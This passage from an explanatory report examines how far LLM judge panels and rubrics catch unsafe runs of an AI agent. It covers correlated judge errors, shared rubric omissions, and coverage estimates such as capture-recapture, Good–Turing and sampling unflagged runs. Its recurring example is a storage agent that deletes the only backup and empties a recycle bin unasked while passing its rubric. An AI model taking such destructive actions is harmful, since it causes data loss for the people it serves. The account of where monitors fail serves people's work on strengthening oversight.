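Kohli also tested whether the models' errors were correlated only because they failed on items that people find difficult. When he shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06. Human disagreement therefore does not explain most of the correlation, though some items may be hard for models in ways that people would not notice. If the same is true of hazards, one human author could add more to a rubric than several more models.

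Human panels had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three datasets of this type, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison favors people because Kohli simulated each human panel by drawing ten labels per item from the answers of the 100 people whose majority determined the official answer. If most people make the same mistake, it becomes the official answer and no longer counts as an error. The result therefore doesn't establish that people writing rubrics would share fewer omissions than models.

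Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers. Their main panel was five small open-weight models (which anyone can download), each with two prompts. The average correlation between judges was only 0.21, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. The researchers then compared several panels on the same 700 pairs of answers, 400 general and 300 about safety.

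| Panel | Judges | Effective number, general | Majority correct, general | Effective number, safety | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| These three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All of the above | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

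The three leading models came from different companies and were right on 91% to 93% of the general pairs, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the small models doubled the effective number of judges because they shared few errors with the leading ones, but the larger panel was no more accurate than the three leading models on the general pairs. A panel with more independent information can still give worse verdicts if many of its members are weak.

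On safety, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy and remained highly correlated. The mixed panel did best there, but with only 300 pairs, its small lead could be due to chance. These results suggest that a company should not treat agreement among three leading models as three separate confirmations that a run was safe.

### Judges that share a rubric

The judges in these panels mostly relied on their own idea of a good answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave every judge the same written criteria. They compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict but write no text. They expected such different designs to err on different cases.

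Three language models mostly repeated the most confident errors of two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The comparison used each decision model's 84 most confident errors on graded scales. For Jev, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its error, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. These are extreme cases, but the language models also repeated Jev's errors in general more often than expected.

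One possible cause of the shared errors is an omission in the rubric. The original human graders followed each benchmark's own instructions, while the models used criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten. On essays by language learners, 36% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with 4% or less for Jev and each of the three language models. If the rewritten criteria left out a convention about when an essay deserves a high level, that omission alone could lead all these judges to make the same mistake.

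Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory and did not test it by adding the conventions. It also doesn't fit the Decider, which read the same criteria and matched the human ratings on these essays about as often as individual raters matched each other. Still, some of the measured error that judges share may come from the text they all read.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, reports much more encouraging results. Two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. Neither model favored its own answers, and six costlier judges gave nearly the same scores.

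Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions. The judges agreed about as well as before when they had the official answer but not the detailed criteria. When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. The scores also rose. A clear standard can evidently remove most of the differences between judges, including any preference for their own model family.

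But this moves the risk of shared omissions into the rubric. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted every rubric from the exam documents, and all the judges used the same ones. If it had left out a requirement, all the judges could have ignored it and agreed just as closely. Similarly, six excellent judges using the storage company's rubric would all give 20 out of 20 to the run that destroyed the only backup. No human examiner graded the exam answers, so Lin's experiment measures consistency better than correctness.

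Having the risk in one place has an advantage, since adding one criterion corrects every judge at once. Lin's exams also came with official answers written by the examining boards. The storage company has no official answer for which files an agent may safely delete, so its judges depend much more on whoever wrote the criteria.

### An experiment on shared omissions

Shared errors in verdicts are a poor guide to shared omissions in rubrics, because a judge chooses from a few options while a rubric's author can write about anything. How much a second model's rubric adds could therefore vary widely. The best method that Zhang and colleagues tested omitted 46% of an expert's criteria. Two models that each omitted 46% would together omit 21% if their omissions were independent and 46% if they were identical.

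An experiment could measure this directly for one agent, such as the storage company's:

1. People who will not write any of the rubrics compile a list of 200 hazards from incident reports, tool manuals and unsafe runs. They record an example run for each hazard and fix the list before the next step.
2. Thirty people from different occupations each write a rubric, and ten models from different companies write three each. Everyone receives the same documents and may write the same number of criteria, since a longer list usually omits less.
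3. Two reviewers who don't know who wrote which rubric decide whether a perfect judge applying it would fail each example run. They record very broad criteria such as "causes no serious harm" separately, because these would cover every hazard on paper.
4. The researchers calculate how strongly omissions correlate between rubrics by the same model, different models, different people, and a person and a model.

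If two models' omissions correlate more strongly than a person's and a model's, the models probably share gaps that people could fill. If all the correlations are about equal, the hazards are probably hard for anyone to think of. The researchers could also merge the rubrics and compare, for example, a combined rubric from three models with one from two models and a database administrator.

The example runs in the third step prevent arguments about whether two differently worded criteria match. At one minute per decision, two reviewers would need 400 hours in total to check 60 rubrics against 200 hazards. At $100 an hour, this would cost $40,000, which a large AI developer can afford.

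The average correlation would not be enough to determine how many hazards every author omits. In the earlier example, where authors omit half of the hazards with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.1, the correlation between two authors is 0.19. The correlation, the average omission rate and the effective number of authors would all be the same if every author overlooked the same 7.5% of the hazards and omitted each of the others with probability 0.24. However, all ten authors would omit 0.05% of the hazards in the first case and 7.5% in the second. The researchers should report how many hazards no author named, how many only one author named, and so on. These counts would also help anyone who estimates coverage from the overlap between lists, since shared omissions distort such estimates.

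Two hundred hazards would be barely enough to distinguish 6.3% from 2.7%. If three authors all omitted the same 13, the true share of similar hazards that all three would omit could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Averaging over many groups of three would reduce the uncertainty from the choice of authors, but not the uncertainty from the choice of hazards.

The list of hazards will also have gaps. If its compilers overlook the same dangers as the rubric authors, the experiment will underestimate shared omissions. Incident reports reduce this problem because they include failures that nobody foresaw, but a model may have read about a well-known incident during training. The most useful incidents would therefore be those that became public after the models' training cutoffs.

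## Statistical methods for estimating coverage

Statisticians have several ways to estimate how much a search has missed. A company could compare hazard lists from independent authors, count the kinds of failure that have occurred only once, review a random sample of unflagged runs, or plant known failures and see how many its judge catches. Only the random sample estimates the missed share directly. All four methods can fail if the people checking overlook the same dangers as the rubric's author.

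### The overlap between two lists

Biologists use capture-recapture to count animals they can't all catch. They catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If the second catch contains the same proportion of marked animals as the whole population, then:

estimated total = (first catch × second catch) / marked animals in the second catch

Suppose two people separately list ways in which the storage agent could do harm. One lists 20 hazards and the other 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the lists contain 25 different hazards, so about 5 are unlisted.

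The formula assumes that the authors work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to think of. Suppose there are 50 hazards. Two independent authors would share about 20 × 15 / 50 = 6, and would share ten or more only about 1.4% of the time. Authors who think alike could easily share ten. The company would then believe that 5 hazards were unlisted when the true number was 25.

Differences in how hard hazards are to notice have the same effect, even if the authors have nothing in common. With the omission rates from the earlier example (0.5 for half of the hazards and 0.1 for the rest), two authors would each list 70 of 100 hazards on average and share 53, so the estimated total is about 92. Their combined list would contain 87 hazards, so the estimate implies that about 5 are missing, when the actual number is 13.

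Authors with different specialties make the estimate too high, because their lists overlap less. If a database administrator lists 20 hazards and a privacy lawyer lists 15, their lists might share only 3, which gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. Choosing such different people still improves the combined list. An overestimate is also safer than an underestimate, since it only leads the company to search for hazards that don't exist.

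The result also depends on which hazards count as the same. If a reviewer decides that two of the ten shared items are different hazards, the estimated total rises from 30 to 37.5 and the estimated number of unlisted hazards rises from 5 to about 10. The company should therefore decide how to match items before it compares the lists.

### The record in software inspections

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, tested it on a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. The standard estimate was too low. They then divided the errors into groups by how many readers had found them and estimated each group separately. This improved the result, but one way of grouping the errors still gave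 too low an estimate and another gave too high an estimate.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) ran a larger test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used data from the NASA experiments by Basili and colleagues, in which professionals read requirements documents with known defects. The data included eight sets of readings, each by six to eight people. They formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects, which ranged from 15 to 29.

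The median estimates from the three steadiest formulas were 36% to 52% too low with two readers and 28% to 34% too low with three. Some other formulas had a smaller typical error but were occasionally far off, and one estimate for three readers was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues concluded that no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. They also tried scaling up the low estimates by the average error on other documents. This corrected the average but not the estimates for individual documents, some of which became far too high.

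For four or more experienced readers, they recommend the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, for k authors:

estimated total = hazards listed + ((k − 1)/k) × hazards that only one author listed

If five authors together list 40 hazards, and 15 of them appear on only one author's list, the estimated total is 40 + 0.8 × 15 = 52, which leaves 12 unlisted. In an earlier report on the same data, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues put the median error of formulas of this type at 5% to 16% with at least four readers. They also point out that underestimates usually do more harm than overestimates, because they end the search early.

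Individual jackknife estimates can still be far off. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* discusses an alternative by Wohlin and Runeson. It sorts the defects by how many readers found each one, fits a falling curve to those counts, and extends the curve to estimate how many defects remain undetected. A procedure for choosing between this method and capture-recapture avoided extreme errors on the NASA documents. The company could calculate both estimates and distrust them if they differ widely.

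None of these formulas can count hazards that no author could have thought of. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which 10 would not occur to any of five authors, and each author names each of the other 90 with probability 0.7. Together they will list about 90, with two or three named by a single author. The jackknife estimate is then about 92, which implies that 2 hazards are missing when 10 are. The NASA documents could not fully show this weakness, because their known defects were ones somebody had eventually found.

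### Failures that have occurred only once

Another method uses failures that have already happened, so it doesn't depend on anyone predicting them. In 1953, I. J. Good published an estimate, now called Good–Turing, of the chance that the next animal a biologist sees will belong to a new species. For unsafe runs it is:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / failures seen

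If reviewers have found 400 unsafe runs, and 12 kinds of failure each occurred only once, then about 3% (12/400) of future unsafe runs should involve a new kind. A kind seen only once could easily have been missed, so a large number of such kinds suggests that others remain unseen.

The estimate needs a lot of data. The storage company's 20 unsafe runs fell into four kinds, which occurred 10, 4, 4 and 2 times. None occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next unsafe run is of a new kind is zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general error margin for the method, which for 20 observations at 95% confidence is more than 100 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 2,600 unsafe runs. The margin covers the worst case, and the actual error is usually smaller, but 20 failures are too few to show that a rubric is complete.

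The company may also want to check the estimate every day and stop testing once it is low enough. This is risky with the ordinary formula, because a company that checks often will eventually see a low value by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit that stays valid however often someone checks it.

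The method works like a series of bets against the claim that at least 1% of runs still bring a new kind of failure. In a simple version, the bettor's money grows by 1% after each run without a new kind of failure and shrinks by 99% after a run with one. If the claim were true, the bettor would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the money by 20. About 300 runs in a row without a new kind of failure would multiply it that much, and the company could then reject the claim. The full method needs more runs because it spreads the money over different bets and starting points, since no one knows in advance when new kinds of failure will become rare. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated checks.

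Li, Hays and colleagues let developers decide what counts as a new failure. One option is to count a failure as new if existing safeguards would not address it. The storage company could count a failure as new if no criterion covers it, and add a criterion whenever a new failure appears. The upper limit would then apply to the fraction of all runs that are uncovered. If that limit were 0.1% and 2% of all runs were unsafe, at most about 5% of unsafe runs would be uncovered. However, someone would have to check each sampled run for failures, including runs the rubric had passed, and a run with a lost backup that nobody noticed would be counted as having no new failure.

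### Hazards a model could list but has not

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to what language models know. Its method, KnowSum, asks a model the same question many times, removes invalid answers, groups equivalent ones and counts how often each item appears. It then uses a smoothed version of Good–Turing to estimate how many new items would appear if the questioning continued.

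In one test, models were asked 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. GPT-3.5 named 868 different theorems and GPT-4o named only 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's estimate was higher because more of its theorems had appeared only a few times.

To test the method, the researchers hid half to three quarters of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden answers contained. The predictions were close, but there were at most three times as many hidden answers as visible ones, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times as many. Some of those totals can't be right. For one Mistral model, the method estimated 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds.

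A company could use KnowSum to decide when to stop asking a model for hazards. After 1,000 requests, the company could estimate how many new hazards another 1,000 would bring, an extrapolation well within the range the researchers tested. This costs little, but the estimate covers only hazards that the model would eventually produce. If the model would never produce the hazard of sole copies, its list could look complete without it.

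### When the agent changes

Good–Turing and its extensions assume that past and future runs come from the same source. A new model, tool or group of users can make different failures possible. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits its claims about reliability to a fixed combination of tasks, users, information sources, policies and other conditions over a set period. If the storage company's cloud provider changed its delete command so that it also removed backups, 10,000 earlier runs without such a loss would provide no evidence about the new command.

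A better model can also fail in different places. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that failures in successive GPT and Mistral models became concentrated in narrower topics. Training against a rubric can also shift an agent's failures. The company should therefore start a new count after each major change. Li, Hays and colleagues' method can correct for a known shift in the mix of tasks, but no correction can reveal failures that were impossible under the old conditions.

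Targeted searches don't provide suitable data for Good–Turing either. The search by Huang and colleagues found 10 groups of failures in DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 4 from standard benchmarks, partly because it kept looking where earlier tests had failed. Targeted searching is good for finding missing criteria, but the proportions it produces don't reflect ordinary use.

### A random sample of unflagged runs

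To estimate the share of bad runs its judge misses, the company has to review runs that the judge passed. By reviewing flagged runs, it can learn only how many of the alarms are false. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that an auditor who checks only the items a filter selects can't put an upper limit on how many the filter missed, no matter how many the auditor checks.

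Suppose the agent completes 10,000 runs. The judge flags 200, and reviewers confirm that 150 of those are unsafe. The company then draws 500 of the 9,800 unflagged runs at random, and reviewers find 3 unsafe ones. The calculation is as follows:

- The estimated number of missed runs is 9,800 × 3/500 = 59.
- The estimated total of unsafe runs is 150 + 59 = 209.
- The estimated missed share is 59/209 = 28%.

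Finding only three missed runs leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for the rate among unflagged runs is about 0.12% to 1.74%, or 12 to 171 missed runs, so the missed share could be roughly 7% to 53%. This range still rules out both a nearly perfect system and one that misses almost everything.

Although only 0.6% of the sampled runs were unsafe, that rate implies many missed runs compared with the 150 caught. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn about the same problem. If 1% of all items matter and an audit shows that the ones a filter misses make up at most 0.5% of all items, the filter could still be missing half of those that matter.

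If reviewers found no unsafe runs among 500 unflagged ones, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the judge had missed at most about 57, so the missed share could still be as high as 28%. To show that it was below 5%, reviewers would have to read about 3,100 unflagged runs without finding an unsafe one. At 10 minutes per run and $100 an hour, this would cost about $52,000, compared with $8,300 for 500 runs. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of choosing which runs to check can greatly reduce the number needed for such a guarantee.

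The company can find more failures for the same money by sampling risky runs more heavily, but it must then weight the results. Suppose 800 of the unflagged runs deleted something permanently, and reviewers read 400 of those and 100 of the other 9,000. If they found six unsafe runs in the risky group and one in the other, they would estimate 12 missed runs in the first group and 90 in the second. Concentrating the sample on known dangers can therefore make the estimate for the other runs very uncertain.

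The company also has to keep the rubric and the judge fixed while it measures coverage. If it reads the three missed runs, adds criteria that catch them and then counts them as caught, the missed share falls to zero, but the company has no evidence that the revised rubric would catch other runs. It needs a new sample to test that.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) shows how much researchers can miss by checking only flagged cases. Its author tested whether coding agents followed written rules, using a text-matching program to flag behaviors such as asking for confirmation. At first, the author checked only the cases the program had flagged. After reading more runs, the author had found 28 in which the agent asked for confirmation, and the program had flagged only 7 of them. The true number may be higher, because nobody read 53 of the unflagged runs.

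A sample of runs also doesn't establish which individual tasks are safe. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a small model 5,694 safety prompts and sampled five answers to each. For 4,923 prompts, none of the five answers failed, but 790 of these prompts (16%) produced at least one failure in 150 further answers. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the overall failure rate, which barely changed with the further answers, from 7.50% to 7.54%.

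The 16% may be too high because an automated judge labeled the answers. If the judge wrongly failed one acceptable answer in a thousand, about 14% of safe prompts would show at least one false failure in 150 attempts. The storage company's 500 runs have the same problem. If reviewers wrongly called 0.5% of safe runs unsafe, they would produce two or three false finds, so someone should check every find again.

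### Sorting the misses

The missed share combines omissions, ambiguities and judge errors. To separate them, the company could proceed as follows:

1. Reviewers who have not seen the rubric decide whether each sampled run was unsafe, using the full record and the state of the affected systems.
2. For each unsafe run that the judge passed, several other people separately apply every criterion, with as much time as they need.
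3. If they all find that a criterion clearly failed, the miss is a judge error. If they disagree about what a criterion means, it is an ambiguity. If none of them can name a criterion that the run violated, it is an omission.
4. They discuss any disagreement, in case one of them simply overlooked a fact in the record.

Suppose the three missed runs are a deleted spreadsheet that an accountant had just opened, a recycle bin emptied without asking, and the lost backup. The first would count as a judge error, the second as an ambiguity and the third as an omission. Each represents 9,800/500 = 19.6 runs. If only the omission is uncovered, the estimated uncovered share is 19.6/209, or 9%. If the company decides that "risky actions" doesn't include emptying the recycle bin, that run is uncovered too, and the estimate doubles to 19%.

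But because the sample contains only one omission, the uncovered share could be close to zero or more than a third. To get an expected 30 misses to sort, the company would need to review about 5,000 unflagged runs, which would cost about $83,000. It should also sort the 150 unsafe runs that the judge caught. If the judge flagged some of them only because it misread a criterion, those runs also belong in the uncovered share, since a perfect judge would have passed them.

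An estimate of coverage can depend more on how a failure is defined than on the quality of the judge. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people checked an automatic flag on agent runs. The first person counted ten events as missed by the flag. Eight were repeats of an identical tool call, which the flag's definition excluded, and the second person agreed that they should not count. Without those eight, the flag caught an estimated 83% of the events that the first person had identified.

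Sorting also depends on what the reviewers notice. If they think like the rubric's author, they may see nothing wrong with deleting an old folder after an employee approved it. They would then find two unsafe runs instead of three, and the company would report a missed share of 21% and an uncovered share of zero.

### Planted failures

A company can also insert failures into the records it gives its judge to test whether the rubric and judge catch them. For example, it could edit the record of a safe run so that the agent appears to send customer data to an outside server. Aich and colleagues instead damaged rubrics to see whether measurements could identify the fault.

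Harlan Mills proposed the same approach for software in 1972, using the capture-recapture formula. Suppose the company plants 40 failures and the judge catches 34, or 85%. If the judge catches real failures at the same rate, the 150 it caught are 85% of a total of about 176, so it missed about 26, or 15%. The random sample gave a higher estimate of 59 missed runs, or 28%.

The planted test could easily give the higher estimate of coverage, because its formula assumes that planted and real failures are equally hard to find. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and others argued that planted software defects are much easier to find than real ones, which are difficult to imitate. The same is probably true of agent failures, because someone who plants a data leak has to think of data leaks first, and the rubric's author has probably thought of them too.

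People who plant failures in agent runs can misunderstand the failures they create. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes tests in which models looked for planted rule violations. Some of the edits also broke a second rule, which the researchers had not noticed, so their original answer key penalized models for correctly reporting it. Even with a corrected key, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the intended violation less often when a run also broke the second rule. Its detection rate fell from 93% to 30% in trading tasks and from 97% to 78% in tasks with other tools.

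The number of planted failures affects the score in a similar way. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well models find known security flaws in program code. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% when each C file contained one flaw but only 44% when each contained five. Finding one of five failures is enough to flag a run but not to learn which criteria are missing, because the other four may never reach the person who revises the rubric.

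Planted failures are most useful for testing whether a rubric catches failures that are rare but disastrous. An agent may never delete an only backup in 10,000 ordinary runs, but an engineer can create ten runs in which it does in a day. If all ten pass the rubric, the company has found a gap in it, although it still doesn't know how often the failure would occur. The people who plant failures should not have read the rubric, and they should draw on incident reports from elsewhere as well as their own ideas.

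### Choosing a method

The costs in this table assume $100 an hour, with four hours for each of five hazard lists, 10 minutes to review a run and 30 minutes to edit one.

| Method | What it estimates | Approximate cost | Result if reviewers share the author's blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | Number of hazards that no author listed | $2,000 for five lists | Heavy overlap makes the lists look nearly complete |
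| Good–Turing | Chance that the next failure is of a new kind | $8,300 for 500 runs, though rare failures need many more | Nobody counts the failures that reviewers overlook |
| KnowSum | Number of hazards a model would eventually list | Thousands of model calls, plus checking | Hazards the model never mentions stay out of the total |
| Sampling unflagged runs | Missed share and, after sorting, uncovered share | $8,300 for 500 runs | Reviewers pass the same unsafe runs, so both shares look too low |
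| Planted failures | Share of chosen failures that oversight catches | $5,000 for 100 edited runs | Nobody plants the failures that the rubric omits |

A company with a new agent could start with hazard lists and planted failures, since neither requires a history of real runs. Once the agent is in use, reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs is a better use of effort. Reviewers who read every sampled run in full can also count new kinds of failure.

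Spending more on any of these methods reduces chance errors but not the reviewers' shared blind spots. To reduce those, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on a reviewer recognizing the danger. It could keep the 500 sampled runs and check them six months later against customer complaints, data losses and failed recoveries. For example, a routine attempt to restore the customer database would fail after the run that scored 20 out of 20, which would reveal the problem even if every reviewer had passed that run.
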